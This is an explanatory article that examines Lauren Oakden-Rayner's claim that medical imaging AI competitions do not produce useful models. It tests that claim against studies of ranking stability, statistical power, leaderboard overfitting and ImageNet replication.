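# Lauren Oakden-Rayner's argument that AI competitions do not produce useful clinical models

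## The 2019 post and how medical AI competitions work

In a medical AI competition, teams write software for one clinical task, such as finding a disease on a scan, and an organiser ranks the entries by how well they do on cases whose answers the teams have not seen. Hospitals and medical societies supply the images, doctors label them, and a website such as Kaggle or Grand Challenge collects the entries and publishes the ranking. *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging* examines who ran 118 of these competitions on those two sites between January 2017 and May 2022, and on what terms.

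In September 2019 the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner published a blog post titled *AI competitions don't produce useful models*. She mainly argues that when an organiser ranks hundreds of entries on one limited set of cases, the winner comes first largely by luck. The winning entry therefore may not be the best, and its methods may not be worth copying.

At the time, Oakden-Rayner was working in South Australia and studying for a PhD in medicine at the University of Adelaide. The university's staff directory later listed Oakden-Rayner as a senior research fellow at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, specializing in medical AI safety. Competitions were one of several things Oakden-Rayner criticized. A few months earlier, in *The best medical AI research (that you probably haven’t heard of)*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) had complained that the papers in the headlines reported only controlled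 experiments, which left open how the systems would perform on real patients.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) prompted the September post by releasing a large set of head CT scans for a contest to detect intracranial haemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the skull. On Twitter, some people doubted that the contest would produce anything clinically useful. Others replied that nobody could overfit because the organisers were keeping back a hidden test set. A previous competition winner defended the contest by saying that nobody means to apply the winning solutions directly.

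A model here is a program that has learned from labelled examples to label new scans. It overfits when it learns quirks of those examples that do not recur in other patients, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and so does worse on new scans than on the ones it learned from. To detect this, developers hold back a test set of cases with known answers, which they use only to score the model. The question on Twitter was whether a hidden test set is enough to guard against overfitting. Oakden-Rayner thought that people in the field "all know" competition results to be clinically dubious, but had never seen a compelling explanation of why, so she wrote one in a day.

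### How a contest runs

The haemorrhage contest shows the usual sequence. It began with scans from Stanford University, the Universidade Federal de São Paulo and Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia. According to RSNA, 140 neuroradiologists volunteered within a day and a half to label them, and the organisers chose 60. These volunteers marked each of 874,035 images, from 25,312 examinations, as normal or abnormal and named the type of any bleeding. According to *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset* (Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues, 2025), the organisers then divided each institution's data into blocks of 500 examinations and set aside the last 100 of each block for testing and validation. Two other neuroradiologists reviewed those cases independently, and no patient appeared in both the training data and the set-aside data.

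Teams received the first training scans, with the radiologists' labels, on 3 September 2019, as AuntMinnieEurope's *RSNA debuts intracranial hemorrhage AI challenge* (2019) reported. In a Kaggle contest, teams submit solutions repeatedly. After each upload, Kaggle soon returns a score and a place in the ranking, according to a Kaggle handbook from Packt. Kaggle bases this ranking, called the public leaderboard, on only one part of the test cases. *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a section of the handbook, says the test cases are usually divided at random. Before the contest closes, each team picks a few of its solutions, usually two, for the final evaluation. Kaggle scores these on the other part of the test cases, and the results, hidden until then, form the private leaderboard, which decides the prizes.

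The evaluation phase of the haemorrhage contest ran from 4 to 11 November. Teams applied their programs to unlabelled test scans, and the organisers compared the output with the radiologists' answers. RSNA (2019) announced the winners in December. Kaggle, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, provided $25,000 for the winning teams to share. According to RSNA's contest page, ten of the 1,345 teams won, and they had to publish their code and a presentation of their solution to collect a prize.

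Those 1,345 teams made more than 22,200 submissions, an average of over sixteen each. A team that submits so often can tune its model to the public leaderboard, but Oakden-Rayner's post is about a different problem. She assumes the best case for the organisers, in which every team tests one model once, and argues that luck still determines the winner.

Teams were still training their models when the post came out, so there were no final scores to criticise, and Oakden-Rayner's verdict on the haemorrhage contest was a forecast. The post's worked examples used figures from other medical rankings, on collapsed lungs, pneumonia and bone X-rays.

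### The argument in outline

Oakden-Rayner reasons in roughly these steps:

1. A hidden test set gives an honest score for one model. A developer who tries many models on it and keeps the best will probably keep an outlier, a model that beat the others partly by chance. Organisers know this, and so they limit each team to one final test, or close to it.

2. The limit does nothing about the number of teams. A hundred teams with one model each have as many chances of a lucky score as one team with a hundred models, much as a few people out of a hundred flipping fair coins will see a striking run of heads. Statisticians call the general problem multiple testing. Oakden-Rayner's name for this version of it is "overfitting of the crowds".

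3. Every test set is an imperfect sample of patients. Oakden-Rayner imagines a small population with three bleeds inside the brain tissue and two outside it, the result of injuries. A random draw happens to pick up mostly bleeds outside the brain. A model that is very good at those, and poor at the kind that most of these patients have, could win on that test set.

4. Larger test sets reduce the error, but contests have far too few cases to separate entries whose scores nearly tie. In the collapsed-lung contest, by Oakden-Rayner's estimate, it would have taken 920,000 cases to tell first place from second, and the dataset held about 3,200.

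5. The winner is therefore not reliably the best entry. The real best performance lies "somewhere back in the pack".

6. The winner's technique is not reliably a good one either. Nobody can tell which of a hundred or more entries used a sound method and which happened to suit the test set.

The point about imperfect samples is stronger than the toy example suggests. A larger sample would fix an unlucky random draw, but the RSNA organisers did not draw at random from the people who have head scans. São Paulo supplied every brain CT from one year, but Stanford selected equal numbers of positive and negative examinations, and Thomas Jefferson searched its radiology reports for mentions of particular types of haemorrhage, as Flanders and colleagues record. This is a sensible way to gather enough bleeds for training, but a test set taken from the same material would keep the same artificial mix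 however large it grew. *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging* similarly finds that the organisers define how diverse a dataset is and what it means for a model to generalise.

Oakden-Rayner still sees some value in competitions. She writes that organisers mostly say they hold them for publicity, "and that is enough, I guess", and she describes the contests as "fun, community building, talent scouting, brand promoting, and attention grabbing". But she ends the post by saying that they do not produce useful models.

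### Three meanings of "useful"

How far the argument reaches depends on what "useful" means, and the debate about competitions mixes three meanings.

The aim of a contest may be to find the model that truly outperforms the others. Organisers often award prizes as if the results can identify it. In the collapsed-lung contest, first prize was $30,000 and the runner-up received nothing. Oakden-Rayner mentions this in a footnote as a sign that the organisers took the distinction between first and second place seriously.

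"Useful" may also describe a model that finds the disease in new patients, whose scans were not used to develop it, whether or not it has outperformed anyone.

Or it may describe a model that makes patients better off when a hospital uses it, which is a much higher standard. In the PhD thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) gives a precedent from breast screening. American programmes widely adopted an older kind of detection software in the 1990s and 2000s. It had done well in tests before its release, but it brought no matching clinical benefit and may have done harm. The direct way to find out whether a model helps patients is a randomised trial, in which researchers use the model in a clinic and measure what happens to patients. Such trials are slow and expensive, and few AI systems had been through one when Oakden-Rayner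 wrote the thesis.

In the 2019 post, Oakden-Rayner defines a good model as one that can detect brain haemorrhages in unseen data, and a bad model as one that cannot. Most of the numbered steps, however, concern whether a competition can identify the best entry. Suppose that fifty teams each built a model that caught 95 per cent of bleeds in any hospital in the world. No test set of ordinary size could rank the fifty correctly, so luck would decide the winner, but the winner would still be a good model by Oakden-Rayner's definition. Getting from "not reliably the best" to "not useful" requires a further premise, that a high score on the competition's test set often fails to carry over to patients elsewhere. The step about imperfect samples gives a reason to expect this, but only trials of the models on other patients can show whether it happens and how badly.

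The post soon spread well beyond its usual readers on Twitter and the forum Hacker News, and Oakden-Rayner added a disclaimer at the top. Much of the misunderstanding came from a passage about ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Oakden-Rayner had suggested that the run of record scores there in the mid-2010s was nothing but "crowdsourced overfitting". Some readers took this to mean that AlexNet, an early winner, was a better model than ResNet, a later winner that researchers had since widely adopted. In the disclaimer, Oakden-Rayner calls that position ridiculous and mentions using ResNets in published work.

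It then separates an architecture, which is a general network design that anyone can train on their own data, from a model, which is one trained copy of that design. Oakden-Rayner had used "useful" to mean a model "that works for the task it was trained on". Contests may well produce good architectures, but the particular implementation a team submits "is not necessarily a useful model".

This is much milder than the title, since "not necessarily useful" allows that some winners may work perfectly well. The concession about architectures also seems to conflict with the claim that contests do not really reveal useful techniques, since an architecture is a technique. The two can be reconciled, because researchers learned how useful ResNet was by using it on many other problems, and could not have learned this from a single leaderboard. On that account, though, a good technique can still first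 appear in a contest, even if the ranking is weak evidence of which technique it is. Oakden-Rayner also concedes in the disclaimer that the post's statistics are wrong, though "in the right direction", and promises a follow-up post to clarify several points.

### What the organisers wanted

RSNA's organisers had already argued for competitions in *Challenges Related to Artificial Intelligence Research in Medical Imaging* (Prevedello, Halabi and Shih, 2019). Luciano Prevedello, the lead author, chaired the society's machine learning steering subcommittee when it announced the haemorrhage results. The paper starts from a shortage of data. Hospitals are reluctant to share scans because patients' details turn up in unpredictable places, such as the file's hidden fields, text burned into the picture, or even a necklace or wristband visible in the image. Labels are also scarce. Members of the public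 could label the photographs in ImageNet, but a CT scan needs a radiologist, whose time is expensive and who may disagree with other radiologists. The paper cites a review of 150 medical imaging competitions up to 2016, which found a median of 15 training cases. RSNA's 25,000 labelled head scans, which any researcher can use for non-commercial work, are therefore a valuable contribution.

They also argue that contests get many people working on a clinical problem at once. Imaging involves far more tasks than one institution could take on, and in conventional research, groups work one after another, each waiting for the last one's paper. In RSNA's 2017 contest, on estimating children's age from X-rays of the hand, more than ten entries outdid the best published algorithms in under three months. That result holds even if luck decided the order at the very top of the ranking, because it concerns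 the leading group as a whole. It does not show how those entries would have done at another hospital.

Oakden-Rayner and Adam Flanders, the neuroradiologist who led the paper on the dataset, agree that the data is valuable. She calls the lack of large, well-labelled datasets the biggest barrier to useful clinical AI and expects the haemorrhage scans to help. He told RSNA that the value of the challenge was "to create a dataset that might lead to a generalizable solution".

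Prevedello and colleagues concede part of the argument about winners. They write that the order of the top entries is sensitive to how the organisers build the test set and measure performance. They add that the only way to learn whether an algorithm works at another hospital is to try it on that hospital's data, and that competitions do not replace ordinary peer-reviewed research. RSNA was less guarded in public. Its contest page describes a competition "to build the most effective algorithm". When RSNA named the winners, Prevedello said that the challenge demonstrated the technology's real potential to improve the efficiency and quality of care. The contest had scored programs against radiologists' labels, and nobody had yet used one of them to treat a patient.

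## Why the top entry may win by luck

Oakden-Rayner explains the role of luck with a coin. Someone claims to own a magic coin and proposes to prove it by getting at least eight heads in ten flips. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, 56 contain at least eight heads, so a fair coin passes 5.5 per cent of the time. Oakden-Rayner puts this just below 5 per cent, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, but the slip does not affect the argument. The owner then gives the same test to 99 other people, each of whom runs it honestly and only once, believing they are the only one. If the coin is fair, the chance that all hundred tests fail is 0.9453 to the power of 100, or 0.4 per cent. There is therefore a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one person will see the coin pass, and on average five or six will.

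This is a small example of multiple testing, in which the people represent teams and the flips represent test cases. A footnote to the post points out that real skill does not remove the problem. A bent coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has only a 17 per cent chance of passing, while at least one of the 99 fair coins will almost certainly pass.

Ten flips is a very short test, though. Over 3,000 flips, about the size of a large medical test set, the bent coin would average 1,800 heads and the luckiest of 99 fair coins about 1,570, so the bent coin would win almost every time. With many entrants, some will always score well by luck, but luck decides the winner only when the real differences between entries are small compared with the noise. The argument depends on how close the top scores are and how many cases it would take to separate them.

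### The post's sample sizes

Oakden-Rayner's main example is the 2019 SIIM-ACR contest, in which teams outlined collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. The organisers used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). *Chest X-ray pneumothorax segmentation using U-Net with EfficientNet and ResNet architectures* (Abedalla, 2021) reports a test set of 3,205 images and scores of 0.8679 for the winner, 0.8665 for the runner-up and 0.8643 for the fifth-placed team.

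The top two entries' scores differ by 0.0014. Oakden-Rayner uses a power calculation to work out that confirming a gap this small would take 920,000 cases. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers planning a study commonly aim for 80 per cent.

That would be enough if only two teams had competed, but 351 did, and each could enter two models. Oakden-Rayner therefore assumes 500 tests and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0001 and keeps the chance of one or more false positives among the 500 tests at or below 5 per cent. The number of cases needed rises to 2.6 million.

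The post then works down the ranking to find the first entry that differs significantly from the winner, and does the same for two other medical rankings:

| Ranking | Test cases | Teams | First place differs significantly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR pneumothorax | about 3,200 | 351 | 192nd and below |
| MURA (bone X-rays) | 207 | 70 | 56th and below |
| RSNA pneumonia | 3,000 | 350 | 30th and below |

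The last row is less damaging to contests than the post implies. Even by this strict standard, the pneumonia contest showed that more than 90% of entrants were worse than the winner. It identified a leading group of 29, though it could not rank the entrants within that group.

According to the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), one of the organisers, the pneumothorax contest also rewarded a leading group rather than a single winner. The top ten teams shared the $30,000 that the post's footnote says went to the winner alone.

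### Checking the calculation

The post shows results from a sample-size calculator without giving the formula. The standard formula for comparing two proportions reproduces both of them:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases for each model, p is the average score and d is the gap. The strictness of the test is set by z_α, which is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.89 for 0.0001. For 80 per cent power, z_β is 0.84. With p at 0.8672, midway between the top two scores, and d at 0.0014, the formula gives about 922,000 cases at the 0.05 threshold and about 2.63 million at the corrected threshold of 0.0001. The corrected threshold is 500 times stricter but requires less than three times as many cases, because z_α only roughly doubles.

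The arithmetic is right, but the formula does not suit the problem. It is meant for outcomes that are either right or wrong, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", whereas a Dice score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Among all sets of scores in that range with the same average, those made up entirely of zeros and ones vary the most, so the formula assumes the greatest possible noise. That assumption is plausible in this contest because many of the X-rays were healthy, and the Dice score on a healthy X-ray is always 0 or 1. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* points out that a model scores 1.0 when it correctly leaves a healthy X-ray blank. A model that draws an outline on one scores 0, since there is nothing for the outline to overlap.

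The post also applies a sample-size calculation, which is meant for planning a study, to a finished contest. The calculation includes a margin (the z_β term) so that an unlucky draw does not hide a real difference. Once the scores are in, a gap is significant if it exceeds z_α times the noise. In the pneumothorax contest, a gap of roughly 0.035 would have been significant at the corrected threshold, but the post's method requires about 0.042. This makes the ranks in the table too low, though it makes no difference to the top two.

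A more serious error is that the formula treats the two models as if they had been tested on different patients. In a contest, every model is tested on the same cases, so a test set with many hard scans lowers all the scores together. Comparing two models case by case cancels this shared noise. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recommends paired tests for this reason. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which counts only the cases that exactly one of the two models gets right.

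Testing both models on the same scans can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose one model is 90 per cent accurate and another 89 per cent. If each is tested on separate patients, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference requires about 14,750 cases per model. If both read the same scans, and only the better model is right on 2.5 per cent of them and only the worse one on 1.5 per cent, about 3,100 cases are enough. If the models made their errors independently, exactly one would be right on nearly 19 per cent of cases instead of 4 per cent, and using the same scans would save nothing.

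Oakden-Rayner admits that the post's statistics are wrong but defends them by saying that nearly all better approaches would need information that public leaderboards do not show. This is true of a paired test, which needs every team's result on every case, while a leaderboard shows only one average per team. As the disclaimer implies, the errors all make the contest look worse at telling entries apart than it was.

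This hardly matters for first and second place. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) found a median correlation of 0.67 between different outlining methods' Dice scores across cases. With that correlation, the contest would have needed about 300,000 cases instead of 920,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, it would have needed about 9,200, nearly three times what it had.

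Allowing for correlation changes the result further down the ranking. *Top 100 solution* (2020) describes an entry that finished in the top hundred with a score of 0.8421, 0.0258 behind the winner. By the post's method, it would take about 8,300 cases to tell the two apart after the Bonferroni correction. With a correlation of 0.67, it would take about 2,800, fewer than the contest had. The line the post draws at 192nd place would then fall somewhere inside the top hundred.

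Organisers have the case-by-case results, and some now run paired tests on them. In a contest on heart scans blurred by breathing, described in *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025), the organisers compared the teams across 120 test cases and corrected for multiple testing. They found no significant difference between the top two teams and declared a tie for first place. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) covers a contest on eye scans with two tasks. In one task, the winner's predictions differed significantly from those of every other team, though ranks three to nine overlapped. In the other, no two teams differed significantly. In a brain MRI contest, described in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), one team was alone in the top tier of the main overall ranking, but a different team led each of the three tasks behind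 that ranking. The organisers advise reading the results as tiers rather than exact places. These contests show that paired tests do sometimes find a real winner, which the coin example alone would not suggest.

### How much luck adds to the top score

The winner of a competition will have the highest score even when its model is no better than the rest. If 350 entries are all exactly 90 per cent accurate and each is tested once on 3,000 cases, chance alone will spread their scores around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. The highest of 350 independent scores is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 91.6 per cent. The extra 1.6 points come from selecting the luckiest result, and they would appear even if nobody tuned a model to the test set.

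The top score exceeds 90 per cent by less when the entries' scores are correlated, because some of the noise moves them all together. At a correlation of 0.8, most of the noise is shared, and the excess is only about 0.7 points. At 0.67, the median Christodoulou and colleagues found for outlining methods, it would be about 0.9 points.

In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculate the top score expected when every entry has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. With 3,000 cases, it is 91.35 per cent for 100 independent entries and 91.73 per cent for 1,000. When they allow for correlation between entries, using a level estimated from models trained on ordinary photographs, the figure for 1,000 entries falls to 91.40 per cent.

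They also add a better entry to 1,000 independent entries with a true accuracy of 90 per cent. Its true accuracy is about 91.1 per cent, a large enough difference to be significant in a simple two-way test, but it has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the top score expected from the others. This strongly supports Oakden-Rayner's claim that the best model may not win, but the result depends heavily on the entries being independent. If their scores correlate at 0.8, the same calculation gives the better entry a more than 80 per cent chance of winning.

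The inflation is worst when the disease is rare, because the score then depends mostly on a few cases. Møllersen and Holsbø re-examine a Kaggle contest on melanoma, a skin cancer present in under 2 per cent of its images. The organisers ranked entries by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The winner scored 0.949, but after adjusting for the number of entrants, Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best true AUC among the entries was about 0.899. They assumed independent entries, which they say exaggerates the correction, and they do not dispute that the winning team deserved first place. In another contest, on diseased cassava leaves, they found that luck was unlikely to explain the top result. The winner scored 91.3 per cent on about 15,000 images, and no other team out of 3,752 came within the margin of error.

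The winner of the 350 equally good entries is still a good model, as with the fifty teams imagined earlier. Its announced score is a point or so too high, but the model is right about 90 per cent of the time on patients like those in the test set. When entries differ in skill, a high score is some evidence of a better model, so the winner will usually be better than the average entrant. Winning by luck does not make a good model bad, so the post goes too far when it describes a competition winner as someone "who happens to get 8 heads while flipping fair coins".

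### What studies of real rankings found

Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, had tested how stable rankings were before the post appeared. They reviewed 150 contests held up to the end of 2016 and obtained the results for each case in 56 outlining tasks from 2015. They drew 1,000 random samples from each task's test cases, with repeats allowed, and ranked the teams again on each sample. With the Dice score, the original winner stayed first in every sample in only 21 per cent of tasks. With two measures based on the distance between outlines, the figures were 11 and 9 per cent. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could have reached first place through the removal of a single well-chosen case.

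Those contests were far smaller than the ones on Kaggle. The median test set across all the tasks in the review had 20 cases, so unstable rankings are unsurprising, and the percentages do not carry over to a test set of 3,000. Another finding in the review does not depend on the size of the test set. In one task, a small change to the distance measure moved the team in tenth and last place to first, and more cases would not have settled which measure was right.

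Christodoulou and colleagues studied papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023, rather than contests. More than 80 per cent of the papers put their top result in bold as evidence of superiority, but at most 13 per cent ran a significance test. For 43 papers on classification and 131 on outlining, the team estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. Unlike Oakden-Rayner's calculation, theirs allows for the overlap between models. The probability still exceeded 5 per cent in 86 per cent of the classification papers and 53 per cent of the outlining papers.

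Many of these claims may be correct, even with a risk above 5 per cent of being false. But in 58 per cent of the classification papers that risk was above 30 per cent, and pure guesswork would give 50. The papers rarely reported how much their models agreed, so the team used typical values from other datasets. The conclusion held when they varied these values. The typical gap between first and second was 0.01, and the typical classification paper tested on 500 images. The team calculated that confirming such a gap would take at least eight times as many. A contest with several thousand cases meets that standard for a gap of 0.01, but the gap between the top two in the pneumothorax contest was only about a seventh of that.

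Repeating a ranking on new patients is a direct way to test whether it reflects more than luck. Sun, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models*, did this for a contest on measuring joint damage from rheumatoid arthritis in X-rays of hands and feet. The organisers scored 13 final submissions on 188 sets of images, then ran all the models on 50 sets of poorer quality from a different clinical trial. They compared the two rankings using a concordance index, which is 1 for the same order and 0.5 for a random one. The index was 0.71 for overall damage, 0.78 for joint narrowing and 0.82 for bone erosion.

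The original ranking therefore matched the ranking on the new images much better than chance, but not all the top teams kept their places. For overall damage and for joint narrowing, teams that had not won prizes did better than the others on the new images. Resampling the original test cases had not revealed this possibility, as it showed no ties for first place in any of the three tasks. With only 50 new sets of images, some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

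In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, the study closest to Oakden-Rayner's subject, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) examined eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle. They measured how much each entry's score changed between the public and private leaderboards, and took the spread of these changes as the noise in the evaluation. They compared this noise with the gap between the winner and the entry at the top 10 per cent mark, which would be around 134th place in a contest as large as the haemorrhage one.

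In five of the eight contests, including the haemorrhage contest, the noise was larger than the gap between the winner and the edge of the top tenth. This supports the post's prediction about the ranking, even though that gap is wider than the one the post considered, between the winner and the runner-up. The measure is rough and may overstate how uncertain the final ranking was, because it includes noise from the public test cases, which don't affect that ranking.

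In two contests, one on signs of covid-19 and one on outlining nerves, the winner's lead did exceed the noise. A large test set may have helped in the nerve contest. Varoquaux's slides, *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, list about 5,500 test images for it, compared with 120 cases for a schizophrenia contest in which the noise was larger than the winner's lead.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina also count the eighth, the pneumothorax contest, as a case of diminishing returns, which makes six in all. Scores there were lower overall on the private leaderboard than on the public one, and the drop was larger than the winner's lead over the top 10 per cent mark. If each team tested only once, picking the winner by luck would not lower scores across the whole field. One possible cause is that the private cases were harder. Another is adaptive overfitting, in which teams tune their models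 to the public leaderboard through repeated submissions.

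## Overfitting to the public leaderboard

Adaptive overfitting happens when a team uses its scores to tune its model to the test cases, so organisers can prevent it by hiding the scores. Hiding them does not prevent selection by luck, which requires only many entrants and which Oakden-Rayner calls "overfitting of the crowds". The hidden test set that people on Twitter cited in defence of the haemorrhage contest therefore protects only against adaptive overfitting.

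### How scores give away the answers

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how a contestant can climb a public leaderboard using only the scores. Their contestant must label every case 0 or 1 and never looks at the data. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses. Each list gets about half the public cases right, and some do slightly better by chance. The contestant discards the lists that scored below half, then gives each case the label that most of the remaining lists gave it. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than it is wrong on the public cases, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list rises in the public ranking, but on any other cases it is still right only half the time.

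The gain grows roughly with the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public cases. With 4,000 public cases, as in Blum and Hardt's simulation, 700 random submissions would raise the public score to about 59 per cent. Sixteen submissions, roughly the average per team in the haemorrhage contest, would raise it to only 51.4 per cent. Limiting the number of submissions therefore helps considerably. Rounding the scores helps only if it is very coarse, to about the nearest 0.016 for 4,000 cases, and Kaggle gave five decimal places. A real team that keeps every change that raises its public score overfits in the same way, though less severely than one submitting random guesses.

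Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the site shows a team a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. This hides small chance differences between submissions, and each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. With k submissions scored on n test cases, the error in a team's reported best score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) under the Ladder, whereas under Kaggle's rule it can grow with √(k/n). When Blum and Hardt tried the random-guess attack on both rules, it inflated the Kaggle score heavily and the Ladder score only a little.

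They also prove that no leaderboard rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if contestants fix all k models before seeing any scores. This error comes from comparing many models on a limited number of cases, which is also why a model can win by luck.

### What a private leaderboard repairs

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on cases for which the site never reported a score, as Kaggle's private leaderboard does. The random guesser would drop back to 50 per cent on it, and any one final entry gets an unbiased score there, however heavily its team tuned it to the public cases. But a team misled by its public scores may choose the wrong models for the final evaluation, and when hundreds of final entries are ranked on the same private cases, luck can still determine the winner.

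Blum and Hardt re-analysed a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, which had the second of these problems but almost no adaptive overfitting. It had 200 teams, 3,600 public cases and 8,400 private ones. The leading entries did, if anything, slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones. Blum and Hardt then made paired comparisons of the top ten public leaderboard submissions on the private cases, correcting for multiple testing. The top submission differed significantly from only two of the other nine.

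### Two small medical contests

In 2017 Kaggle ran a contest to predict from chest CT scans whether a patient would develop lung cancer within a year. The prizes totaled $1 million, and 394 teams completed every phase. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the public leaderboard used only 198 patients, and that one participant worked out all their diagnoses from the scores.

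The leak came from the scoring measure, log-loss. For each patient, a team submits a probability of cancer. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the team gave to the actual outcome, averaged over all patients, so lower is better. Suppose a team submits 0.5 for everyone except three patients, who get 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Those three patients have eight possible combinations of diagnoses, and each produces a different score. The leaderboard showed scores to five digits, which is enough to tell the eight apart, so a single submission reveals all three diagnoses. The same precision also allows more than three patients to be decoded at a time. A participant published the method during the contest, and several others used it to get perfect public scores.

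The organisers decided the prizes on 506 other patients, whose scans they released only after the teams had handed in their models, so the leak did not give away the final answers. But two of the final top ten teams, and 11 of the top fifty, had done worse on the public set than 0.69, the score a team gets by submitting 0.5 for every patient. Across all the teams that finished, public and final scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23.

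Yu and colleagues see this as a reason to worry about whether the models generalise. But it is poor evidence of adaptive overfitting, which would have made those teams' public scores better than their final scores, not worse. The gap could reflect noise in scores on only 198 patients, or the newer, higher-quality scans in the final set. Some teams may also have stopped caring about the public ranking once perfect scores had made it meaningless. The private set closed the leak, but its 506 patients were far too few to rank the top four teams reliably, because their final scores ranged only from 0.39975 to 0.40183.

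A 2026 contest shows adaptive overfitting more closely, because one contestant kept a record of it. The task was to measure muscle thickness and the length and angle of muscle fibre bundles in ultrasound images. The organisers used 103 frames for the public leaderboard and 206 for the private one, and the final ranking listed 690 teams. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) describes the entry that finished 69th. Many of Kooklan's submissions differed from an earlier one in a single respect, so after the contest Kooklan could see how each change had affected both scores.

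Kooklan made 20 late corrections, such as adding 3 per cent to the fibre lengths from certain scanners. Only 9 moved the public and private scores in the same direction, about as many as expected by chance. Larger changes were more dependable. Of the 29 that shifted the public score by at least 0.01, 23 shifted the private score the same way.

The late corrections to Kooklan's main entry reduced its public error by 0.009 but did not help on the private frames, where they raised the error by 0.0003. That did almost no harm, since the entry's final error was 0.276. Kooklan also built a more cautious version that used one overall adjustment to length instead of separate ones for each type of scanner. It did worse on the private frames, perhaps because Kooklan had chosen that adjustment on the same 103 public frames. These results come from a single entry, and nobody knows whether the other 689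 teams' late corrections fared any better.

### What 120 contests showed

Serious adaptive overfitting looks rare across Kaggle as a whole. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If teams were fitting their models to the public cases, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled.

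The most detailed analysis covered the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly. In all but one, public and private scores rose together. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would do most damage, the two scores still matched closely in two of the four largest contests. In the other two they differed by about one percentage point, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

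Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps, and each had an unusual test set. One did not split its cases randomly. Another took all its test cases from brain recordings of seven people. A third had only 90 public cases, and the last two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases. Roelofs and colleagues do not rule out mild overfitting in the other contests, because the gaps were often larger than a random split would produce, especially among the top submissions. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. Many medical contests have far fewer. The lung cancer contest had 704 in all, and the pneumothorax contest, where scores were lower on the private leaderboard than on the public one, had about 3,200.

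Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, also conclude, from 15 years of the site's data, that models built there generalise solidly on average.

These findings are good evidence against widespread adaptive overfitting, but they barely weaken Oakden-Rayner's argument. If the 350 equally good entries imagined earlier had competed, their public and private scores would have agreed on average. Roelofs and colleagues would rightly have found no adaptive overfitting, but the winner would still have won by luck. The team deliberately did not study changes in rank, because noise alone can reorder entries with close scores. The four largest accuracy contests had at least 139,000 private cases each, so luck mattered much less in them than in a medical contest with 3,000.

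### Was ImageNet progress overfitting?

The claim that ImageNet's record scores came from "crowdsourced overfitting" is easier to test. Seven months before Oakden-Rayner made it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues reported a directly relevant experiment in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, hired people to label them under nearly the same instructions, and ran existing models on the new set.

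Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The pattern across models did not fit overfitting, although the drop itself looked like it. Later models followed more years of tuning to the old images, so overfitting should have lowered their accuracy the most and shrunk their lead. Instead, each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent and a large version of ResNet fell from 78.3 to 67.0, so ResNet's lead grew from 21.8 points to 23.

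Oakden-Rayner had already denied in a disclaimer that AlexNet was the better model, but the figures are also evidence against the post's claim that crowdsourced overfitting produced most of the progress between AlexNet and ResNet. If it had, most of ResNet's lead would have disappeared on new photographs.

The argument about luck is better supported at the very top of the table. The model ranked first on the old images dropped to third on the new ones, and the model ranked fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2 per cent on the new images to one decimal place. Their scores on the old images had differed by only 0.4 points.

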